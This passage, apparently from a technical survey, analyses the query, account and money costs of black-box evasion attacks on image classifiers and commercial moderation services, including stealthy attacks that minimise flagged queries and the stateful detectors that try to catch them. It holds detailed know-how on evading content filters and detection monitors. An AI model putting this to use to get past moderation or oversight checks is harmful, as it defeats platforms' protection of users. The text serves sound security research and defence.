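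The evidence for this improvement is thin. The test set had only 100 tweets, and the percentages imply that 26 were in the smaller class, so 19.23% is five tweets. Across both classes, active learning led to 19 errors and random selection to 31. The random baseline is also oddly weak. A thousand extra labels hardly improved it, although the surrogate trained on 5,000 random labels did far better.

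*Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, a companion paper by Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019), attacked the same classifier with generated data. A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other, one to generate examples and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Adding 100 generated examples to 100 real ones cut the surrogate's overall disagreement with the classifier from 45.0%, little better than guessing, to 27.4%. With 3,000 real labels it was 25.8%, so the generated examples seemed to replace nearly three days of queries. With 300 generated examples, disagreement rose to 31.8%, which Shi and colleagues attributed to errors in the generated labels.

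A surrogate that is wrong about more than one tweet in four is still a poor copy. It is unclear whether it would help with evasion, because Shi and colleagues had no correct labels to check against and so gave no evasion results in the 2018 paper.

For images, attackers can often download surrogates instead of training them. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports an untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision that used 20 surrogates and changed the top label of 91 out of 100 images, averaging 2.9 queries per image. At 1,800 queries a minute, the 290 queries take about ten seconds. Surrogates can also make targeted attacks efficient, at least in the laboratory. In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), the best surrogate method succeeded on 75% to 96% of images, depending on the target model, with a median of 11 to 14 queries. The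 method of Ilyas and colleagues averaged 29,000 to 44,000 queries on the same models. A rate limit does almost nothing against such surrogate attacks, because nearly all the computation happens on the attacker's computer.

### When delay matters

How much a delay matters to an attacker depends on what the adversarial example is for. Kaznacheev and colleagues designed a patch that a person wears on the forehead to defeat face recognition, using up to about 20,000 queries to a model they ran themselves. They argue that commercial rate limits make large attacks slow. At Azure's limits, their attack would take 33 minutes on a paid tier or 17 hours on the free one, which hardly matters to someone who will wear the patch for months. A spammer advertising a sale that ends on Sunday has less time, and so does someone trying to spread a banned video while people are still looking for it. An attacker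 without a deadline can even benefit from waiting if the provider's detector discards old queries.

A long attack also runs the risk that the provider updates the model, which may move the decision boundary after the search has spent days approaching it. Ilyas and colleagues published an altered photograph of two skiers that fooled Google Cloud Vision. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* reports that by March 2019 Google had retrained the model and the picture no longer worked. The efficiency of that paper's own attack on the service also changed considerably between January and May 2019. Other models stay the same for much longer. In May 2026 the only dated version of OpenAI's moderation model available was from September 2024, so an attacker apparently had at least 20 months to attack the same model.

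Time is a bigger problem when an attacker targets many images. The earlier example of 10,000 targeted images needs 115.5 million queries, which would take 45 days at Google's default limit and 27 days at Amazon's limit of 50 a second. Sending them all to Google within a month, as the price estimate assumed, would require a higher limit or more than one account.

### Several accounts, and the cost to honest customers

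A rate limit alone can slow an attacker who has several accounts but can't stop them, because each account has its own allowance. At 20 queries a minute each, a hundred accounts would finish a million queries in about eight hours instead of the 35 days one account would need, for whatever the extra accounts cost. The extra accounts wouldn't shorten the wait between rounds, so the Boundary Attack would still take 23 hours per image, but the attacker could work on more images at once.

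Some providers give new accounts less capacity. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Google requires Gemini customers to pay $100 and wait three days after their first payment before they reach the second paid tier. The third tier requires $1,000 and 30 days. A batch of new accounts therefore provides less capacity than the same number of accounts at the standard limits.

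Lowering everyone's limits would slow attackers further, but honest customers also send queries in bursts. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, one customer asked for an increase from 10 queries a second to 150 (pritesh botrecruits.com, 2025, *Azure Face service quotas and limits*). The customer had more than 8,000 people registered to clock in by face, most of them between 9 and 10 in the morning. Spread evenly over the hour, 8,000 queries would be about two a second, but if everyone arrived at once, the last person would wait about 13 minutes under the 10-query limit.

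Microsoft will raise the limit on its general image-analysis service from 20 requests a second to 50 or higher for customers who submit a brief business justification. Other customers have to work around the limits. AWS's *Improve scalability for Amazon Rekognition stateless APIs using multiple regions* describes software that divides a customer's traffic between two regions, doubling the limit from 50 to 100 requests a second. In *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer objects that users of the moderation model reach the token limit before the request limit. Even the top tier allows only 500,000 tokens a minute for 5,000 requests, an average of 100 tokens each.

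*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a more targeted defence against model copying. A customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it gets an answer, and the puzzle becomes harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model. Ordinary users would need less than twice their normal time to get answers, while many attackers would need far longer. Because the difficulty depends on each user's own history, an attacker could probably weaken this defence too by dividing the queries among several accounts.

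## When some queries cost far more than others

The estimates of money and time above give every query the same weight. That suits a paid service, which charges the same fee whatever the answer, but it is less suitable for a social network, where uploading a forbidden picture may lose the user their account and uploading an ordinary one carries almost no risk. Debenedetti and colleagues argued that, because of this difference, the total number of queries is the wrong measure of what an attacker stands to lose.

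### The case for counting flagged queries

The argument starts from what attackers want to evade. A classifier that protects a platform usually looks for bad content, such as pornography or malware, so some of its classes are forbidden. A query is flagged if the model puts it in a forbidden class, regardless of what it actually contains. A picture of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography therefore counts as flagged, while a pornographic picture that gets past the filter does not.

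Flagged content then brings penalties. A platform expects ordinary uploads and does little about them until there are very many, but it blocks forbidden ones and may restrict, suspend or delete the account behind them. An evasion attack can't easily stay clear of these penalties. It starts from a forbidden picture and finds the decision boundary by querying points on both sides of it, and the points on the wrong side are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore proposed that attackers minimise

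$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of having one flagged. Dividing by $c_0$ gives the cost in units of one ordinary query, $Q_{\text{total}} + \rho\, Q_{\text{flagged}}$, where $\rho = c_{\text{flagged}}/c_0$ is the cost ratio. At a ratio of zero this is the usual query count. At a ratio of 1,000, an attack with 1,000 queries, half of them flagged, costs as much as 501,000 ordinary queries.

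The premise about penalties holds only for some targets, such as a platform that filters its own users' uploads. Customers pay a commercial moderation service to check pictures that may be forbidden, so the service has no reason to punish them for sending such pictures. The cost ratio is therefore close to zero for the services in the price tables above.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how many flagged queries existing attacks make by running them against a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they treated each photograph's own class as forbidden and counted a query as flagged if the model still gave that label. The table gives the median counts and the share of queries used for single tests of one point rather than for measuring the distance to the boundary.

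| Attack | Limit on the change | Total queries | Flagged | Share flagged | Share spent on single tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% | 2% |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% | 100% |
| Sign-Opt | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% | 77% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% | 93% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% | 92% |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% | 36% |

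At least half of the queries are flagged in every case. Attacks that query random points around the boundary should have shares near 50%, since about half of those points fall on each side. The Boundary Attack has the highest share because most of its proposed moves fail, and each failure is a flagged query.

Within each limit, the attack with the fewest total queries also has the fewest flagged ones, so the usual measure, total queries, ranks these attacks correctly but is misleading about how much they cost. HopSkipJump makes 1,752 queries to attack one image, which would cost less than $3 at Google's fee for labelling images. But 953 of those queries are flagged, and they would use up 137 accounts on a platform where an account survives seven violations.

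### The egg-dropping problem

Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that measuring the distance to the boundary resembles a well-known puzzle, in which someone with a few identical eggs must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. Only eggs that survive can be reused. In the attack, the ground floor is a picture that the model already misclassifies, the top floor is the original prohibited picture, and a broken egg is a flagged query.

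If the boundary could be at any of 1,000 positions, a binary search finds it with about 10 queries, of which 5 are flagged on average. If flagged queries are very expensive, the attacker can instead use a line search, which starts at the misclassified picture and moves one position at a time until a query is flagged. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. As a compromise, a two-stage search moves in steps of about 32 positions until a query is flagged, goes back one step, and then checks the positions in between one by one. This takes up to 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

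| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 100 | Cost at ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 | 60 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Two-stage | 63 | 2 | 83 | 263 | 2,063 |
| Line | 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The best choice changes where two of these costs are equal:

$$10 + 5\rho = 63 + 2\rho \;\Rightarrow\; \rho \approx 18 \qquad\qquad 63 + 2\rho = 1000 + \rho \;\Rightarrow\; \rho = 937$$

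Binary search is therefore cheapest below a ratio of about 18, the two-stage search between 18 and 937, and the line search above that. These thresholds are approximate because the flagged count for binary search is an average, while the query counts for the other two are worst cases. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, a line search takes about 500 queries on average and a two-stage search about 32, which lowers the thresholds to roughly 7 and 470. A search can also have more stages. With three, the worst case is about 30 queries and three flagged. Using the original counts, this is the cheapest option for ratios between 10 and 33.

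An attack can save flagged queries this way only when it measures distances. Locating the boundary among 1,000 positions takes about 10 bits of information. A binary search gets about five queries flagged, so it gains two bits per flagged query, while a line search gets only one flagged and gains all ten bits from it. When an attacker tests scattered points near the boundary, about half are flagged in any order, so the attacker gains only about two bits per flagged query. Lowering that share would require knowing in advance which side of the boundary each point is on, which is what the tests are meant to determine.

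Sign-Opt and HopSkipJump use most of their queries on such tests, so they gain little from a better search. Opt uses 98% of its queries to measure distances and gains a great deal, although it is still the least efficient attack in the table by total queries. Debenedetti and colleagues also proved upper bounds on flagged queries that favour Opt. For $T$ steps on an image with $d$ values, the bound is on the order of $T^2/d$ for Opt's gradient estimator combined with a line search, compared with $T^2 d$ for Sign-Opt's. These bounds differ by a factor of $d^2$, about 23 billion for a 224 by 224 colour image, but the advantage in experiments was tiny by comparison.

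### What the new attacks saved

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt four attacks around these searches and called the new versions stealthy attacks. They tested them on 500 images for each of three tasks: the ImageNet test described above, a classifier that separates dogs from everything else, and an openly available pornography detector that had been used to clean a large collection of web images. They allowed at most 1,000 flagged queries per image, reasoning that a platform with any monitoring would stop a longer attack.

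The new versions needed 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. Opt improved the most, from 4,975 to 686, partly because the original version was so inefficient. HopSkipJump needed only 953 without any changes. A hybrid that used Opt's gradient estimate in HopSkipJump had the lowest count under the ℓ2 limit.

Under the ℓ2 limit, reducing flagged queries required many more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that total queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,420. Their detailed results apply these factors only to unflagged queries, which makes the increase in the total about half as large. The next table gives estimated counts for the ImageNet test, based on the detailed results.

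| Attack | Limit | Unflagged queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, original | ℓ2 | 799 | 953 |
| Opt with line search | ℓ2 | 1.67 million | 686 |
| HopSkipJump hybrid with line search | ℓ2 | 1.13 million | 611 |
| RayS, original | ℓ∞ | 84 | 244 |
| RayS with line search | ℓ∞ | 287 | 103 |
| RayS with two-stage search | ℓ∞ | 77 | 138 |

The hybrid avoids 342 flagged queries by making more than 1.1 million additional queries, so it is worthwhile only if having a query flagged costs over 3,300 times as much as making one. Opt with a line search would need a ratio of about 6,300 to beat the original HopSkipJump. Two-stage searches don't make these attacks worthwhile either. With a two-stage search, the hybrid needed more flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump and about 30 times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that ℓ2 attacks on real security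 systems may not be cost-effective.

RayS is a much better case. It tries a new direction and measures the new distance only if that direction improves on the current one. The measurement needn't be exact, because the attack can continue once the distance has fallen by a worthwhile amount. The new version stops the line search once the distance is 10% shorter than before, often without any flagged query. With a two-stage search, it needs fewer flagged and unflagged queries than the original, so an attacker would prefer it even if flagged queries cost nothing extra. The full line search becomes cheaper than the two-stage search when a flagged query costs about 5 times as much as an unflagged one.

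### The test on a commercial detector

Debenedetti and colleagues then used both versions of RayS to attack an unnamed commercial pornography detector. The detector grades each image from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain nudity or adult content, and they counted grades 4 and 5 as flagged. They used 200 ImageNet photographs that the open detector had confidently classified as pornographic.

The detector was harder to evade than the laboratory models, probably in part because it accepts only images with 8-bit colour values. The attacks reached a median change of 32/255, four times the limit in the laboratory tests. People would notice a change of that size but would still recognise the picture. The original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues put the increase in total queries at 21%, but these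 counts imply 38%. On the same counts, the stealthy version is cheaper when the cost ratio exceeds 0.9.

The researchers assumed that an attacker would need a new account after every seven violations, so the stealthy attack would use 12 accounts and the original attack 25. The detector they tested did not penalize violations. It was a paid service that charged the same for every query, so the stealthy attack, which makes more queries, would have cost more there. The experiment shows that the method works on a real classifier, but the saving in accounts comes from applying a social network's rules to a different company's product.

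### Estimating the cost ratio from platform rules

If an attacker's main expense on a real platform is accounts, and each account allows $M$ unflagged uploads or $V$ flagged ones before the attacker must replace it, a flagged upload costs roughly $M/V$ times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues looked for both numbers in the published rules of Facebook and X (formerly Twitter).

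For Facebook, they cited a restriction after seven violations and a limit of 1,000 photos per album, from which they inferred that a user could upload thousands of pictures without raising suspicion. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they guessed to mean five to ten. They then made what they called an educated guess that one account could make at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones, and used that range for the cost ratio.

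The range looks high even on Debenedetti and colleagues' own numbers. At 2,400 posts a day and five to ten violations, X's rules give a ratio of 240 to 480 for a one-day attack and 720 to 1,440 for a three-day attack. Reaching a ratio of 10,000 would take three to six weeks of posting at the limit, but they assumed that an attack should last no more than a few days. Facebook's album limit is even weaker evidence, because it caps the number of photos in an album, not how many a user can upload before the company reacts.

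Meta's rules also don't support the account estimate's assumption that an account is lost after seven violations. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the seventh strike on Facebook brings a one-day ban on posting, the eighth three days, the ninth seven days and the tenth 30 days. An attacker who reaches seven strikes could wait a day and continue with the same account, at least for a while. But according to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, the company may remove an account after five strikes, or after a single violation if it is severe enough. With five violations per account, the attack on the commercial detector would use 16 accounts in the stealthy version and 35 in the original. The ratio between the two hardly changes, but the number of accounts depends heavily on which rule Meta applies.

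Not every flagged query becomes a strike. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, whether a removed post brings a strike depends on its severity and context. Several posts removed at once may count as one strike, and strikes expire after a year. The company decides whether a query flagged by a classifier leads to a strike against the account, and how often this happens isn't public.

A recent case suggests that accounts can last much longer than the estimates assume. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined the permanent ban of an Instagram account. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and it still hadn't reached the threshold for automatic removal. Meta banned it only after staff reviewed two posts that threatened a journalist. The restrictions only stopped the account from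 broadcasting live, and a single case doesn't establish a typical number. But the Board also found Meta's rules on suspension and removal unclear, and noted that the restrictions Instagram applies before a ban aren't public, so outsiders can't expect to calculate a precise cost ratio from these rules.

The evidence from X is now out of date as well. X's help page lists a limit of 50 original posts and 200 replies a day for unverified accounts, although further down it still mentions 2,400 updates a day. PhilSTAR Life's *Free accounts on X are now limited to 50 posts a day* (2026) reported the lower limit in May. With five to ten violations per account, a three-day attack from an unverified account would have a cost ratio of 15 to 30 using only original posts, or 75 to 150 using replies as well. Ratios in that range favour a two-stage search in most cases and rule out the ℓ2 attacks that make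 a million queries.

Pornography is a poor example for X. Euronews (2024) reported that the platform formally allows consensual adult content as long as users label it and don't display it prominently. A filter may therefore recognise a picture as adult even when the user has broken no rule. The example fits Facebook better, since Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy makes removal the default for sexual imagery.

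### When unflagged queries add up

Stealthy attacks treat unflagged queries as practically free. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026) objected to this in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* and designed attacks that account for the costs of both flagged and unflagged queries. Their preprint, *Rewriting the Budget*, illustrates the objection with X's old limit of 2,400 posts per account per day. It estimates that the stealthy version of HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If an account survives ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts. If the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches the daily limit, the million unflagged queries use about 400 accounts.

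The two numbers measure different losses. A suspended account is gone, but one that has reached its daily limit can post again the next day. One account could post the million queries in 417 days, and ten accounts could do it in about six weeks. The million also seems too high. The detailed results of Debenedetti and colleagues imply about 1,900 unflagged queries for each flagged one, rather than 10,000, so 100 flagged queries would come with about 186,000 unflagged ones. At the old limit, one account could post those in 77 days.

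The objection still holds after these corrections. An attacker in a hurry would need far more accounts for the unflagged queries than for the flagged ones, and X's lower limit makes the imbalance worse. At 50 posts a day, making 186,000 queries from one account would take about ten years.

Salmani and colleagues changed two parts of the usual attack. The first is the search for the boundary, which usually halves the remaining interval. Their version splits it in the proportion $1 : c^\star$, with the short part next to the misclassified picture. They define $c^\star$ as the whole cost of a flagged query when an unflagged one costs 1. Under the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, a flagged query costs $c_0 + c_{\text{flagged}}$, so $c^\star$ equals the cost ratio plus one. The difference is negligible at a ratio of 1,000, but a ratio of 1 corresponds to a $c^\star$ of 2.

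If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, a query at this point is flagged with probability $1/(c^\star+1)$. Flagged and unflagged answers then contribute equally to the expected cost of the query. With $c^\star = 1$ the method is a binary search. As $c^\star$ grows, the first step gets shorter until the method becomes a line search. The preprint proves that the expected cost of finding the boundary to within a fraction $\tau$ of the interval is at most of the order of

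$$c^\star \, \frac{\log(1/\tau)}{\log(c^\star + 1)}$$

The cost of binary search grows as $c^\star \log(1/\tau)$, so the uneven search reduces the cost by a factor of about $\log(c^\star+1)$. In a test on 100 images with $c^\star = 1{,}000$, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the uneven search.

The preprint also describes the uneven split as minimising expected cost, which isn't quite right. With 1,000 positions and $c^\star = 100$, binary search costs about 500 units on average and the uneven search about 260, but the older two-stage search costs only about 225. At $c^\star = 1{,}000$, the uneven search becomes a plain line search and costs about 1,500 units, compared with nearly 2,000 for the two-stage search. The main advantage of the uneven search is that it adjusts to any cost ratio without the attacker having to choose the number of stages.

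The other change is to the single tests that Debenedetti and colleagues found hard to improve. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of HopSkipJump's random points from the boundary a little way into the unflagged region, so that fewer than half are flagged, and then give each flagged answer more weight. If 90% of the points are unflagged, for instance, a flagged answer counts nine times as much as an unflagged one. A lopsided sample gives less information per query, so the best distance to move depends on the cost ratio. They calculate that distance by assuming that the boundary is nearly flat close to the current point, which may not be true for every model.

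This second change matters more for attacks like HopSkipJump, which use most of their queries to estimate directions. The published abstract reports gains of up to 40%, measured by the size of the change to the image, not by total query cost. The table shows the preprint's median ℓ2 distances for attacks on ResNet-50 with $c^\star = 1{,}000$. Each attack had a budget of 250,000 units, enough for at most 250 flagged queries.

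| Attack | Original | With both changes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 23.72 | 12.28 | 48% |
| GeoDA | 10.80 | 5.78 | 46% |
| CGBA | 9.97 | 6.23 | 38% |
| SurFree (search only) | 17.49 | 7.59 | 57% |

SurFree doesn't estimate directions, so only the new search applies to it. Some of these reductions exceed 40%, but they don't translate directly into money. The preprint's results for another classifier, ViT-B/32, give some idea of the saving. With $c^\star = 100$, the modified SurFree came closer to the original image for 10,000 units than the unmodified version did for 15,000, so it saved at least a third of the cost.

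When a flagged query cost only twice as much as any other ($c^\star = 2$), the gains on ResNet-50 were small, as expected, and GeoDA did slightly worse with both changes than without them. On ViT-B/32, however, the changes cut HopSkipJump's distance from 18.3 to 2.7 at the same ratio. Such a small difference in cost can hardly explain so large an effect. More likely, the original attack was performing poorly on that model. If so, some of the gains at higher ratios may have the same cause.

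The comparison with stealthy attacks is more convincing. On ResNet-50, all four modified attacks beat the stealthy HopSkipJump at ratios of 10,000 and 100,000, and also when only flagged queries counted, the case the stealthy attack was designed for. For attacks under an ℓ2 limit, there now seems little reason to make a million queries to avoid a few hundred flagged ones. Salmani and colleagues didn't test ℓ∞ attacks, so the stealthy RayS remains the cheapest of the tested methods under that limit.

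Surrogate models can reduce flagged queries further. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training a surrogate on the target's answers also requires flagged queries, but ready-made surrogates avoid those queries. The attack on Google Cloud Vision with 20 surrogates stopped at the first success, so on average only about two of its 2.9 queries per image would have been flagged. If each account were allowed seven violations, one account would be enough for three images.

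## Detection based on past queries

A commercial moderation service has no reason to punish its customers for flagged queries, but it can detect an attack by comparing each query with earlier ones, which is called stateful detection. Most attacks change an image only slightly from one query to the next, so an attacker's queries usually resemble one another far more than an ordinary customer's do.

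Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first scheme of this kind against adversarial examples. The provider stores each account's recent queries separately. A neural network turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, and images that look alike get similar lists. When a query arrives, the provider averages its distances to the 50 nearest stored queries. If the average is below a threshold, the provider cancels the account and deletes its stored queries.

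The scheme is meant to make attacks expensive, not impossible. An attacker can open another account and carry on, but each account has some cost because it requires, for example, a valid credit card or phone number. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore measured security by the number of accounts an attacker uses up for each adversarial example.

### Accounts used per adversarial example

The rule needs 50 stored queries, so it can't detect anything before an account's 51st query. Ordinary attack queries are so alike that detection nearly always comes at that point. An attack with $Q$ queries therefore uses up about

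$$A = \frac{Q}{k+1}$$

accounts, where $k$ is the number of neighbours required. With $k = 50$, the 14,700 queries of the Boundary Attack cost 288 accounts. Halving the queries would halve the accounts, and an attack of 50 queries or fewer would cost none. The surrogate attack on Google Cloud Vision, which averaged 2.9 queries per image, is far below that limit.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where the model returned only labels. The first three attacks are targeted and the last is untargeted.

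| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Accounts | Queries per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,700 | 288 | 51 |
| Label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| The same, modified to make queries less alike | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Attack through a surrogate trained on the answers | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The modified attack used 66 times fewer accounts than the original. Each account lasted 2.7 times as long, but most of the reduction came from a 24-fold drop in queries. The modified attack also failed on about a quarter of the images. If a failure uses as many accounts as a success, the modified attack needs 128 accounts per success and the surrogate attack needs 586, although the surrogate attack has the lowest count in the table.

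Later attacks need far fewer accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks against the 2019 scheme on the same image collection and used between 2 and 21 accounts per success. Better methods explain only part of the drop, since the Boundary Attack itself took 14 accounts instead of 288. This was probably because Feng and colleagues counted any wrong class as a success and measured the change to the image differently.

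CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and larger images usually take more queries to attack. At 51 queries per account, the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed on ImageNet would require about 53,000 accounts. But Chen, Carlini and Wagner didn't test whether their detector works on images as large as ImageNet's.

A provider could also make an attacker use up accounts faster by requiring fewer neighbours. With ten neighbours, the Boundary Attack would need up to 1,336 accounts. But the provider would then need a much lower distance threshold to avoid false alarms, and an attacker could avoid detection with smaller differences between queries.

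### The cost of keeping one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also estimated what it would cost to complete an attack from a single account without being caught. They assumed that the attacker knows in advance whether each query would trigger a detection. Real attackers wouldn't normally know this, because the provider keeps the comparison network secret, so the estimates are generous to the attacker. The estimates use the modified attack, which triggers $d = 97$ detections.

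Suppose first that the provider keeps each query for $t$ hours. The attacker has to wait for the stored queries to expire before every query that would trigger a detection, so an attack that would trigger $d$ detections takes about $dt$ hours. With $t = 100$, that is 9,700 hours, or 404 days. The attack still takes 13,400 queries, which cost $20 at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000.

If the provider keeps the last $N$ queries instead, the attacker can fill the store with unrelated queries. The attack then takes about $dN$ queries in total. With $N = 10{,}000$, it needs 970,000 queries, which cost $1,455 (Chen, Carlini and Wagner round this to $1,500) and take nine hours at Google's limit of 1,800 queries a minute.

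The first design delays the attacker by more than a year but adds no expense, while the second adds expense but very little delay. Many attackers would not pay the $1,500. Avoiding one detection takes 10,000 queries, or $15, so anyone who can replace an account for less than that would rather lose the account.

Storing more queries would raise the cost of avoiding a detection. If the provider kept each account's last 100,000 queries, that cost would be $150, and the store would take up only about 51 megabytes per account. But a new honest query would be more likely to resemble a stored one by chance, so the provider would have to lower the distance threshold or accept more false alarms.

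### One store for all accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) objected in *Blacklight* that cancelling accounts does little against an attacker who has many. The 2019 scheme clears its store of past queries after every detection, so it catches only about one attack query in 51. In their tests it caught 1.0% to 1.8% of attack queries, and attackers who continued after being detected succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

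The Blacklight defence keeps one store of past queries for all accounts and rejects any query that closely resembles an earlier one. Switching accounts doesn't help the attacker, because the earlier queries remain in the store. Blacklight detected at least 95% of the queries in every attack tested except the Boundary Attack, where it detected 62% to 95%. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

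The provider empties its store of past queries once a day to save space. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next reset would have needed 1,092 days on average with the fastest attack on CIFAR-10. That attack took only 1,125 queries, which would cost $1.69 at Google's price, so neither the query count nor the cost indicates how long an attack takes under this defence.

### What detection costs the provider

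Storage is a minor expense for a service that receives a million queries a day. A query stored as a list of 256 numbers takes up 512 bytes, so keeping 100 hours of queries requires 2.1 gigabytes. At the price that Chen, Carlini and Wagner used, $0.026 per gigabyte per month, this costs about six cents a month. Storing the original images, at 224 by 224 pixels, would cost about $16 a month. The service would take in $1,500 a day at Google's fee.

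Comparing the images directly takes much more computation. Li, Shan and colleagues needed 23 minutes on a six-core server to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others. If a provider receives a million queries a day and empties a shared store daily, each new query must be compared with half a million earlier ones on average, which would take about 8,000 such servers.

Blacklight avoids this by reducing each image to a fingerprint of 50 short codes and looking for matching codes, which takes about the same time however many past queries are stored. Newer defences are also fast enough. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured delays of 2 to 15 milliseconds per query, depending on the image collection. At 15 milliseconds each, a million queries would take about four hours on one large server.

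Storing queries in compact form also reduces the risk to privacy. Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that a provider who stores complete pictures keeps customers' data for longer than strictly necessary. Blacklight computes its codes with a one-way function, so someone who stole them couldn't easily reconstruct the pictures.

False alarms are potentially the largest cost. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger a detection if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. If every detection cancels an account, one Boundary Attack would cause 288 cancellations that day, and most of the other 1,000 would affect honest customers. A customer who sends 1,000 queries would have a 63% chance of losing the account.

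The provider earns $1.50 from the 1,000 queries that produce one false alarm. If a wrongly cancelled account costs more than that in lost business and complaints, false alarms cost the provider more than the service earns. Chen, Carlini and Wagner accept that a lower false-alarm rate may be necessary in practice. A customer with few, varied pictures would probably have a lower rate anyway, because a small store contains fewer near neighbours.

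Customers with fixed cameras can be mistaken for attackers because they send many similar pictures, as the company that wanted to clock in 8,000 people by face would every morning. Two of the newer defences try to tell such traffic from attacks. *Query Provenance Analysis* links each query to the most similar earlier one and judges the whole chain, since attacks form larger and more regular chains. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) first picks out similar queries and then tests whether each score depends on the ones before it, as happens in an attack because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers.

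The next table gives the share of honest queries that each defence wrongly flagged as attacks. PIHA is another defence with a shared store. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 2,000 of the 7,000 honest images were camera stills.

| Honest traffic | Defence | Wrongly detected | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames of faces | Blacklight | 31.68% | 316,800 |
| Video frames of faces | PIHA | 23.66% | 236,600 |
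| Video frames of faces | Query Provenance Analysis | 0.23% | 2,300 |
| Photographs and camera stills | Blacklight | 31% to 42% | 310,000 to 420,000 |
| Photographs and camera stills | Lee and colleagues | 0% to 6% | up to 60,000 |

Blacklight's false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs was below 0.1% in its original tests, so the rate depends mostly on who the customers are. All the defences in this table can reject a query without cancelling the account, which makes a false alarm much less harmful. But a camera operator who lost a third of all answers would still need another provider.

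### What adapted attacks cost

A provider can catch more attacks by treating less similar queries as suspicious, but this also causes more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* calls this trade-off fundamental. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter in this way, its false alarm rate on about a million small images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. At those rates, a service with a million queries a day would get 9,000 false alarms instead of 2,000. The attacks that Feng and colleagues had adapted to stateful defences all still succeeded more than 63% of the time against the stricter version.

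Against the standard versions of four defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 scheme, at least one attack succeeded on 99% or more of the inputs in each dataset. Feng and colleagues estimate that, at $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the additional queries would cost less than $1 in an example with small images. Their highest estimate is about $18, for a targeted, label-only attack on ImageNet.

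The estimate leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Against Blacklight, the $18 attack succeeded on only half the images, and a failed attempt that reached the cap of 100,000 queries would cost $100 to $150. The estimate also leaves out the cost of accounts. One account may be enough if the provider only rejects queries, but a provider that closed accounts after repeated rejections would add a cost that Feng and colleagues didn't estimate.

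Newer defences resist the adapted attacks better in their designers' own tests. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports that these attacks succeeded against its defence 4% of the time on average, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The highest success rate against its defence was 20%, for an attack that sometimes found an adversarial example within ten queries, before the defence had enough evidence to act.

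Lee and colleagues ran two adapted attacks against the first stage of their defence, on 20 images from each of two collections. Neither attack succeeded on any image within 50,000 queries, which would cost $75 at Google's price. But failing on all 20 images is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, one success would cost about $540 on average, again excluding the cost of accounts.

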